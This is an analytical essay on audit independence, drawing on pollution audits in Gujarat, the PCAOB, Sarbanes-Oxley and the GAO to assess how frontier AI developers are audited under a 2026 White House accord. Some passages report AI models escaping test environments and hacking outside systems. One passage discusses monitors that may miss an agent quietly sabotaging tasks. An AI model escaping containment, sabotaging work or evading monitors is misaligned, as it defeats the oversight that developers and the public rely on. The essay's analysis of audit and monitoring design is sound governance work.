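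Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the travel, sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

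1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

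Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An invented reading in that range puts the plant within the limit without being suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

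Under the new system, that share fell to about 5%. Better audit firms do not explain the change, because several firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This pattern makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so they risked the most from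 an honest report. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarge the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The plants received all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. They found that reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, though the evidence does not come from randomisation.

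Two conditions of the trial may be hard to reproduce. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not have to impose a levy on the plants. The regulator also had a record of punishing polluters. Where nobody acts on audits, more honest reports would give plants little reason to clean up.

Gujarat later redesigned its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment of environmental auditors, but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks. India may therefore adopt random assignment without the other parts of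 the package.

### Factory audits and the case for rotation

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm conducted in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for differences such as the number of earlier audits. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

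This gap is much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brand still reads the report and can send the auditing firm more work. The study also counts only the violations that auditors reported, with no back-checks to show how many they missed. Human Rights Watch gives a more direct account of the pressure. Auditors described requests to delete findings, or to leave serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or in separate emails.

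Short and colleagues also found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may look in the same places as last time. Teams with more training reported more violations, and so did teams with more experience, up to a point. Mandatory rotation could therefore lose some of its benefit if the replacement auditors are novices.

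Research on company accounts is also mixed. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an audit firm's first three years with a client, when it knew the business least, and found no increase after many years. But in China, where audit partners have to rotate, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to the accounts just before and just after a change of partner. Outgoing partners have a reason to be careful if they expect their successors to read the files.

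These findings are consistent if changing the audit partner helps but changing the whole firm loses too much knowledge. American law requires only the partner to change, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of compulsory rotation of firms. The European Union also requires listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years. Gujarat's old three-year limit shows that rotation alone does little, because the next auditor also wanted the plant's money.

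### How the PCAOB checks auditors

Before Sarbanes–Oxley, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The Act created the PCAOB as an outside body to review them instead. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it, but registration is little evidence of quality. Of the 1,444 registered firms, 863 do no audits of the kinds the board oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

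The board inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly those they consider risky and some at random, and examine the auditor's files. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's figures contain a material error.

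For a year, the PCAOB keeps secret any criticisms of how a firm controls the quality of its work. If the firm has not fixed the problem by then, the board publishes the criticisms, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to meet the deadline. The board can also fine auditors and bar them from auditing listed companies.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six largest firms:

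| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Other auditors do worse than the four largest. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. Worldwide, regulators found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected that year, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% by 2022 and has risen every year since.

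Falling rates do not prove that inspection works, since firms might have improved anyway or learned which files inspectors like to see. Lamoreaux (2016) used a better comparison. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors into their countries, so the board could inspect the auditors of only some foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but all three results suggest better audits. They also suggest that the possibility of inspection affects audits that are never inspected.

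### Too good to be true?

The combined deficiency rate of the four largest audit firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of such a drop by chance at about one in 14,000 and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. A firm can privately challenge a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. The PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025, but the dates stretched over nine weeks in 2026. This might mean that some firms had findings removed, though the essay describes this as speculation.

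There are reasons to doubt the suspicion. The decline began in 2024, and the two smaller firms in the table also improved. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reported progress in the 2025 inspections before the new board members took office. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits, which would lower the rate even if the firms had not changed and nobody had interfered. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps the drafts and challenges secret.

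The suspicion exists because the PCAOB has had two difficult years. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent his career at EY, one of the firms he now oversees, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the board's 2026 budget fell about 9%, to $362.1 million, and members' pay fell by roughly half.

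Enforcement has weakened too. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June 2026 it proposed to drop a rule that would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Two months later it planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But in November it set up five enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026).

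SEC chair Paul Atkins defends tighter control of the PCAOB. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he calls SEC oversight "a crucial check" on a board with considerable power, and says the fee that funds the board is in effect a tax on companies. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member asks why falling deficiency rates should not lead to a smaller budget when rising rates had justified a larger one. A smaller budget would be reasonable if the rates fell for reasons unrelated to inspection, but if the threat of inspection keeps them low, cutting inspections could push them back up.

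Congress had tried to protect the board from this kind of pressure by letting the SEC remove members only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down this restriction, ruling that it left the President with too little control. Since then, the SEC has been able to remove members without good cause.

### Licences and accreditation

Inspectors examine finished audits, but most other checks, such as licensing and accreditation, assess the auditor. An American accountant needs a licence, which is a legal permission to practise, from a state board that sets an exam and can take the licence away. Accreditation is similar recognition for an organisation, such as a body that certifies companies against ISO 27001. A national accreditor reviews the body's files and watches some of its auditors at work.

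| Check | What the overseer looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the auditor is on a list | Almost everything about quality |
| Licence | Education, exams and past misconduct | A qualified person who does careless work |
| Accreditation | The auditor's procedures, staff and a few jobs | Ordinary jobs that the accreditor does not see |
| Inspection | The files of selected audits | Evidence that never reached the files |
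| Back-check | The thing the auditor measured | Problems that neither measurement can detect |

The auditors who failed in Gujarat were certified. In 2012, a fire at a clothing factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues recount that auditors had certified only weeks earlier that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. According to Delve, licensed auditors issued its disputed SOC 2 reports.

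Accreditation can also recreate the original conflict of interest, because certification bodies pay fees to their accreditors. Similarly, an American accounting firm in the AICPA's peer review programme picks and pays the firm that reviews it. Still, some entry requirement is better than none. AI has had no body to decide who may call a test an audit, or even who may use another organisation's method. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group.

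### Evaluators who need access more than fees

AI evaluators can face a conflict of interest like the auditor's even when developers don't pay them. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs access to models that only the developers can provide. Without access, an evaluator has little to publish and may struggle to attract staff and donors. A developer who is unhappy with a report can give another group early access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

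Staff also move between AI developers and auditors. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano led a safety team there, founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and later became head of AI safety at a US government institute. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. Such people know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, which makes them better auditors, but they may also have friends at the company or hope to work at one that pays far more than a non-profit can.

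A company that hires its examiners can learn what they plan to examine. The audit firm KPMG recruited former employees of its regulator, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million SEC penalty for this and for its staff's cheating on training exams. An AI developer that hired someone who writes an evaluator's secret tests would gain even more useful information, because it could train its model on similar questions.

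Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait for a period before moving between auditors and AI developers, in either direction. Disclosure takes little effort, but a waiting period would temporarily remove experts from a field where few people can examine the inside of a frontier model. A narrower rule, like the one in Sarbanes–Oxley, could stop an evaluator's former staff from running the safety programme they had assessed, but leave them free to take other jobs. The White House accord does not define independence and includes none of these measures.

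### Four ways to change who is in charge

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Inspecting auditors' work is the part of the PCAOB model with the best evidence behind it. But such a body would be exposed to political control. The SEC could replace most of the PCAOB's leaders and shrink its budget within months, and frontier developers matter far more to governments than accounting firms do. A government could tell the overseer to go easy on national champions it wanted to move fast, or to be harsh with a developer it disliked. An overseer with its own source of income and members appointed by several institutions would be harder for a government to control, although in the United States the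 Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on the PCAOB limits how far Congress can shield such a body from the president.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a less ambitious first step, in which companies, donors, investors and insurers fund published analyses of how good the audits are. Nobody would be required to act on the analysts' findings, but government ministers couldn't fire them.

A regulator could instead assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, where audit firms offered more capacity than the trial could use. Frontier AI has no such surplus of auditors. Suppose four organisations could carry out a full audit, and a rotation rule barred any that had audited the same developer in the past three years. By the fourth year, only one would remain eligible. Some organisations also specialise in one area, so a random draw might send experts in biological weapons to review a company's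 security. For now, the regulator might do better to approve or reject the developer's choice and to prevent the developer from dismissing an auditor partway through. Random assignment could come later, or start with common products such as hiring tools, which many more firms can test.

After Enron, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that companies insure investors against errors in their accounts, and that the insurer hire and pay the auditor. An insurer that has to cover losses wants an accurate audit, but it is liable only up to the policy's limit. If an audit lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save society an average of $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $1 million, about the cost of a moderate-assurance audit, so it would have little reason to buy one. Insurers have also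 asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance suits frequent, limited losses, such as an AI agent's wrong refunds, better than the rare disasters that frontier audits mostly address.

The last option is a levy. Listed companies and brokers already pay one that funds the PCAOB, though they still pay their own auditors directly. An AI levy could go further and pool all audit fees, as in Gujarat. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one company might supply a third of the money, and could threaten to challenge the levy in court or move its work abroad. Politicians could also still interfere with the budget. The PCAOB lost $20.6 million from its 2026 budget because the White House budget office ruled that automatic federal spending cuts apply to it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*.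 Fixing the amount of the levy in law for several years would help with both problems.

None of the four addresses every problem, and some depend on each other. Somebody has to choose who receives money from a pool and check the work of an assigned auditor. Back-checks look easiest to start with because they require neither a new way of paying auditors nor many auditors who can do full-scale audits.

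### A small market without a rulebook

The PCAOB oversees a market with thousands of listed companies, so a large accounting firm that loses one client over a bad report still has many others. An AI evaluator that loses one frontier developer loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate, and METR now has teams inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An entire evaluation organisation could come to depend on one developer as a few Houston partners depended on Enron.

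A small market also makes auditors hard to punish. Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms, and in 2005 prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million to avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters, partly because they were concerned about losing another firm. An overseer that withdrew accreditation from one of the few capable AI evaluators might leave some developers with no competent auditor. The overseer would need milder penalties, such as fines, published criticism or bans on individual staff.

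PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient because auditing standards specify what evidence an auditor needs. AI evaluators have no settled professional standard for how many times to try to break a safeguard, or for how much evidence they need to call a model's risk "low". An overseer that set such rules today could force everyone to use methods that soon become obsolete. It could still check simpler things, such as whether evaluators tested the version they named, kept their records, disclosed their funding and reported the tests that went badly.

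It could also repeat a random share of their tests. This would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, since a saved copy of a model, unlike a factory's smoke, does not change from week to week. The developer would have to keep that copy and let a second team use it. Repeating the tests would expose invented or careless results but not a badly designed test, because a second team that ran it correctly would get the same misleading answer.

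## Internal controls and board oversight

Companies rely mostly on their own internal controls to keep their records accurate between outside audits. A phone company, which sends out millions of bills in that time, might use software that rejects a bill with no customer attached, or compare its ledger with its bank balance every month. If these controls work, the auditor can check fewer bills. AI evaluators also depend on the developer's controls. METR's small team at Anthropic could not have read the 481 million transcripts that the company's software searched for break-ins.

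### WorldCom's internal auditors

Many large companies also employ internal auditors, who check whether the other controls work. The best-known is Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the American phone company WorldCom.

WorldCom paid other phone companies to carry some of its customers' calls, a running expense that should have reduced its profit at once. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team discovered that the finance department had recorded $3.8 billion of these payments as assets, as if the company had bought equipment. The team did some of the work at night so that colleagues would not notice. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She reported to him on day-to-day matters but could also go to the board's audit committee, and she took the problem to its chairman. The board dismissed Sullivan that June. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen,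 had not found the false entries.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes this division of work as three lines. The first line is the people who run the business and its everyday controls, such as a bank's loan officers. The second is specialists who set risk limits and monitor whether the first line keeps to them, such as the bank's credit risk department. The third, internal audit, examines the work of both and reports to the board, so that executives cannot hide what it finds. Internal audit should not design or run the controls, because it would then be checking its own work.

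Most large banks had such an arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Traders could assume that the risk department would catch their mistakes, while risk staff often lacked the standing to overrule anyone who made money. JPMorgan Chase's traders repeatedly breached the bank's risk limits in 2012. Auditors cannot tell from an organisation chart whether a bank's head of risk can stop a profitable trade, or whether an AI company's safety team can stop a profitable launch.

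### What Sarbanes–Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom disclosed the false entries. Besides its rules on auditors' independence, the Act gives four duties to the listed company and the people around it:

- The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they know of no material falsehood in it, that they have evaluated the controls, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.
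- Management must publish a yearly assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting.
- The outside auditor must give its own opinion on those controls. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from this duty in 2010.
- The audit committee, besides hiring the auditor, must set up a way for employees to raise concerns about the accounts anonymously. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company.

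Management and the auditor both need a standard for judging the controls, and nearly all American companies use one from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing associations. The central concept is a material weakness, a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error reaching the accounts. A company with even one material weakness cannot report that its controls are effective, although its accounts may be correct. The rule is useful because it makes companies disclose serious flaws before they lead to errors or theft.

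### Costs and benefits

The SEC expected management's yearly assessment to cost about $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's fee. After the first year, a Financial Executives International survey of mostly large companies found that total costs averaged more than $4 million. Regulators relaxed the auditing rules in 2007, and an SEC survey then found that the average total cost had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

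The rules on control reports were hardest on small companies. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rules first applied. Those just above paid much higher audit fees and reported their profits more cautiously, and on balance compliance reduced their market value. The comparison is good because companies on either side of the line were otherwise alike, but it covers the expensive early years and measures only shareholders' gains and losses.

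Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies that did not need an auditor's opinion on their controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that some of them lost $719 million in earnings because of control weaknesses they had failed to disclose and repair. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on a model of which companies had undisclosed weaknesses.

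Companies' reports on their internal controls often miss material weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later corrected their accounts and turned out to have had material weaknesses when they made the errors. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. Managers have little reason to look hard for weaknesses they would have to disclose.

On this evidence, control reports probably help on the whole but are poor value for small companies. Frontier developers are large. OpenAI, for example, was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A similar report on its safeguards, at a few million dollars a year, would be a trivial expense, but the time it took from the company's safety researchers would matter more.

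### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document has one page of commitments and one of signatures. It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

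Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces nearly all of the accord's wording. The accord has "four layers of controls and audits", which are similar enough to the arrangements for company accounts to compare the two.

| Layer of the accord | Counterpart in company accounts | What the counterpart has and the accord lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking | Controls over bookkeeping | Regular certification by named executives, with criminal penalties |
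| An internal team that ensures the controls work and problems get fixed | The risk department and internal audit | A separation between people who fix problems and people who check the repairs |
| An external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The accounting firm's opinion on controls | A licensed auditor, an outside standard, a yearly deadline and a published opinion |
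| An independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that problems get fixed | The audit committee | A legal definition of independence, the power to hire the auditor, and a channel for anonymous complaints |

The internal team's job combines two of the three lines. A team that gets a faulty monitor repaired has a stake in finding that the repair worked. The accord lets companies split the job, and they would be wise to do so. One group would oversee the safeguards every day, and another would report to the board committee and have no role in repairs.

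The external auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A filter designed to block only the crudest requests for help with a chemical weapon would pass if it blocked those requests. A review against a developer's own safety framework has the same weakness.

The board committee might also be less independent than its title suggests. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, including those on the audit committee. But the law fixes the audit committee's duties, whoever sits on it. The accord, as its signatories describe it, is a promise among companies, and a board could narrow the committee's role under it without breaking any law.

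### Two deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committee is softer, as each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

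Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will apply. A contract signed in December will have to leave the criteria open or let the company fill them in afterwards. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each adopt different ones, although the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could meet the existing deadline by signing a contract on 30 December and receive its first report two years later. The accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, which criteria apply, and what happens to a company that fails to keep its commitments.

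### The argument over a voluntary start

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, and that the vice president praised this preference on the day of the signing. Two signatories were more modest. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used almost the same words.

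The best argument for the voluntary accord is speed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Congress was at an impasse on AI and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report. Even Sarbanes–Oxley, which Congress passed unusually fast, did not produce auditors' opinions on controls until more than two years later. The AI companies gave themselves three months to hire an auditor. They can also revise a voluntary standard as models change, whereas a rushed law might have required methods that researchers would soon abandon. The accord still leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

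Supporters of self-regulation outside the government also liked the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Some critics doubt that any voluntary promise can work. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, since the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Duball notes that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account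 is right, people at OpenAI saw the problem, but the company lacked a way for their warnings to change the decision. A fourth layer helps only if the committee also hears from people the executives did not choose to send.

The other camp, made up of auditors, accepts the accord's structure and wants rules for the people who will do the assessments. Desai, of Schellman, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope, and then reports favourably on those controls. The accord does not forbid this. She wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they begin, explain their methods and submit to outside quality review. She also warns that a very expensive process would shut out smaller developers. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut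 by careless ones.

Both writers work for companies that sell such services, and an accreditation requirement would suit Schellman better than a small research group such as METR. The complaint about independence is still valid because it matches what happened in Gujarat and at Enron. The case for accreditation is weaker. Desai herself observes that assurance firms and technical evaluators each know only part of the subject, so a rule written by accountants could easily exclude the people who know how to test a model.

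I would put more weight on the missing finish date than on either complaint.

 A poor first report could at least be criticised and improved, whereas a report with no due date gives critics nothing to examine.

### Internal audit at a frontier developer

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, first circulated in 2023. He writes that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also expects the function to slow work down and warns that senior managers may capture it.

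Suppose a developer's policy requires software to monitor every task its AI agents perform inside the company. An internal auditor would get a list of last month's tasks from the records of computing use, which people outside the monitoring team keep, and compare it with the monitor's log. If the computing records show 40,000 tasks and the log shows 38,800, then 1,200 tasks were not monitored. The auditor might trace most of them to a new group of computers that nobody had connected to the monitor. The auditor would then report the gap to the board committee, naming the executive who must close it and the deadline, and repeat the comparison after that date.

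This routine could catch faults like Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier, which a monthly comparison might have cut to a few weeks. Internal auditors can also read details of training that a company would never show an outsider. Their weakness is that they are employees, and many staff at AI developers own shares that may gain value if a launch goes ahead. The board committee should therefore set the chief auditor's pay, preferably in cash, and be the only body that can dismiss that person.

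The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, already includes a commitment of this kind. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that the company manages systemic risk adequately. An internal audit function or an equivalent supports that person, with outside assurance where appropriate. Unlike the White House accord, the code separates this job from both managing and monitoring the risks. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

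### When nobody knows whether a control works

Accounting rules already classified a payment for carrying this month's calls as an expense, so to show that WorldCom's entries were wrong, Cooper only had to establish what the payments were for. Most bookkeeping controls depend on similar agreement about what a correct entry looks like.

The internal auditor in the example above can establish that the monitor ran on 38,800 tasks. But it is a research question whether the monitor would detect an agent quietly sabotaging one of them, and even the engineers who built it may not know. The company can plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 45 of 50, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches between 78% and 97% of misbehaviour like the planted examples. That estimate doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, and a capable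 model might misbehave in one of those ways.

A finance chief who finds a material weakness in a company's financial controls can usually hire staff or replace software and report a year later that the problem is gone. Anthropic's safeguards against the most pervasive unknown misalignment would also have a material weakness, since the company itself rated them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. But a developer that applied this test to its safeguards against misalignment might have to report the same weakness every year, because nobody yet knows how to fix it.

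## What happens after an audit: publication, correction and penalties

An audit only produces information, which has to reach someone with power over the auditee to change anything. That could be a legislature that sets the auditee's budget, a court, a bank or a large customer. Cynthia Cooper's discovery ended the false entries at WorldCom because she took it to directors who could dismiss the finance chief. The users of AI evaluations often lack that kind of power.

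### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The GAO cannot order a federal agency to do anything. It publishes recommendations, and the head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. GAO staff then check on progress at least once a year and post the results in a public database. The GAO also writes to department heads about its most important recommendations. In April 2025 it had 13 of these priority recommendations for the State Department. By September 2026 the department had carried out six, and the GAO had dropped two from the priority list and added four, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

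In fiscal year 2025, the implementation rate for GAO recommendations was 77%, against a target of 80%. The rate was 70% the year before, but the two figures are not comparable because the GAO now gives agencies five years instead of four to act before it counts a recommendation as a failure. The GAO says it made the change because problems have become more complex and involve more agencies. That is plausible, but part of the apparent recovery comes from the longer window.

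The GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* puts the savings from its work at $62.5 billion for fiscal 2026. The GAO takes most of its estimates from outsiders, such as the agency concerned or the Congressional Budget Office, and needs evidence that its work led to the change. It can count up to five years of savings from one action. The total still depends on the GAO's own judgements about whether it deserves credit.

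Some of the savings show how an auditor without enforcement powers can get results by persuading the legislature, even if the audited agency disagrees. In 2024 the GAO reported that the Navy had begun building a new class of frigate before finishing the design. The following year, Congress agreed with the auditors and cut about $1 billion, the price of one ship, from the Navy's request for the programme.

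This depends on Congress paying attention. The GAO testified at 46 hearings in fiscal 2025, about half its target, partly because committees held fewer hearings. By April 2026, Congress had also left open 277 of the more than 1,150 recommendations the GAO had made to it since 2000 (GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*).

*Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* (Paul, 2026) gives other reasons for delay. Leaders change, money runs short, and findings often arrive too late to use. Recommendations that are vague or cover several faults at once are hard to close. Some agencies formally accept a recommendation but have no plan to carry it out. Paul, a former federal executive who also worked for an inspector general, suggests shorter and faster reports, including interim ones.

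An AI evaluator could build a database like the GAO's at little cost. It would list each recommendation to a developer, the developer's reply, and what the evaluator found a year later. Readers would at least see which promises the developer had not kept. But METR and Apollo Research have no equivalent of Congress, which can press agencies to act on the GAO's recommendations.

### Tax bills, audit opinions and contracts

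A tax audit leads more directly to a consequence. If the examiner finds unpaid tax, the IRS proposes a bill that includes interest and often a penalty, usually 20% of the underpayment, or 75% for fraud. A taxpayer who thinks the examiner made a mistake can go to the agency's appeals office and then to the Tax Court, which hears the case before the taxpayer has to pay. If the taxpayer loses and still refuses to pay, the IRS may seize wages or a bank account.

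Company auditors have no such powers, so investors and lenders impose the penalty instead. The SEC generally rejects a listed company's accounts if the auditor's opinion is qualified or adverse, so companies usually correct the figures first. Auditors more often warn that a company may not survive the next year, and many loan contracts then let the bank demand its money back. Chen, He and colleagues (2016) found that American companies whose auditors had modified their opinions paid higher interest, borrowed less and more often had to pledge assets. Lenders may already have known about some of the trouble, so the opinion may not explain the whole difference.

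In cybersecurity, a company that fails an audit can lose a certificate or a contract, and one that hides the failure from the US government can face a lawsuit. The defence contractor MORSECORP told the Defense Department in 2021 that it had scored 104 on a security self-assessment whose scale runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant hired by MORSECORP told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act.

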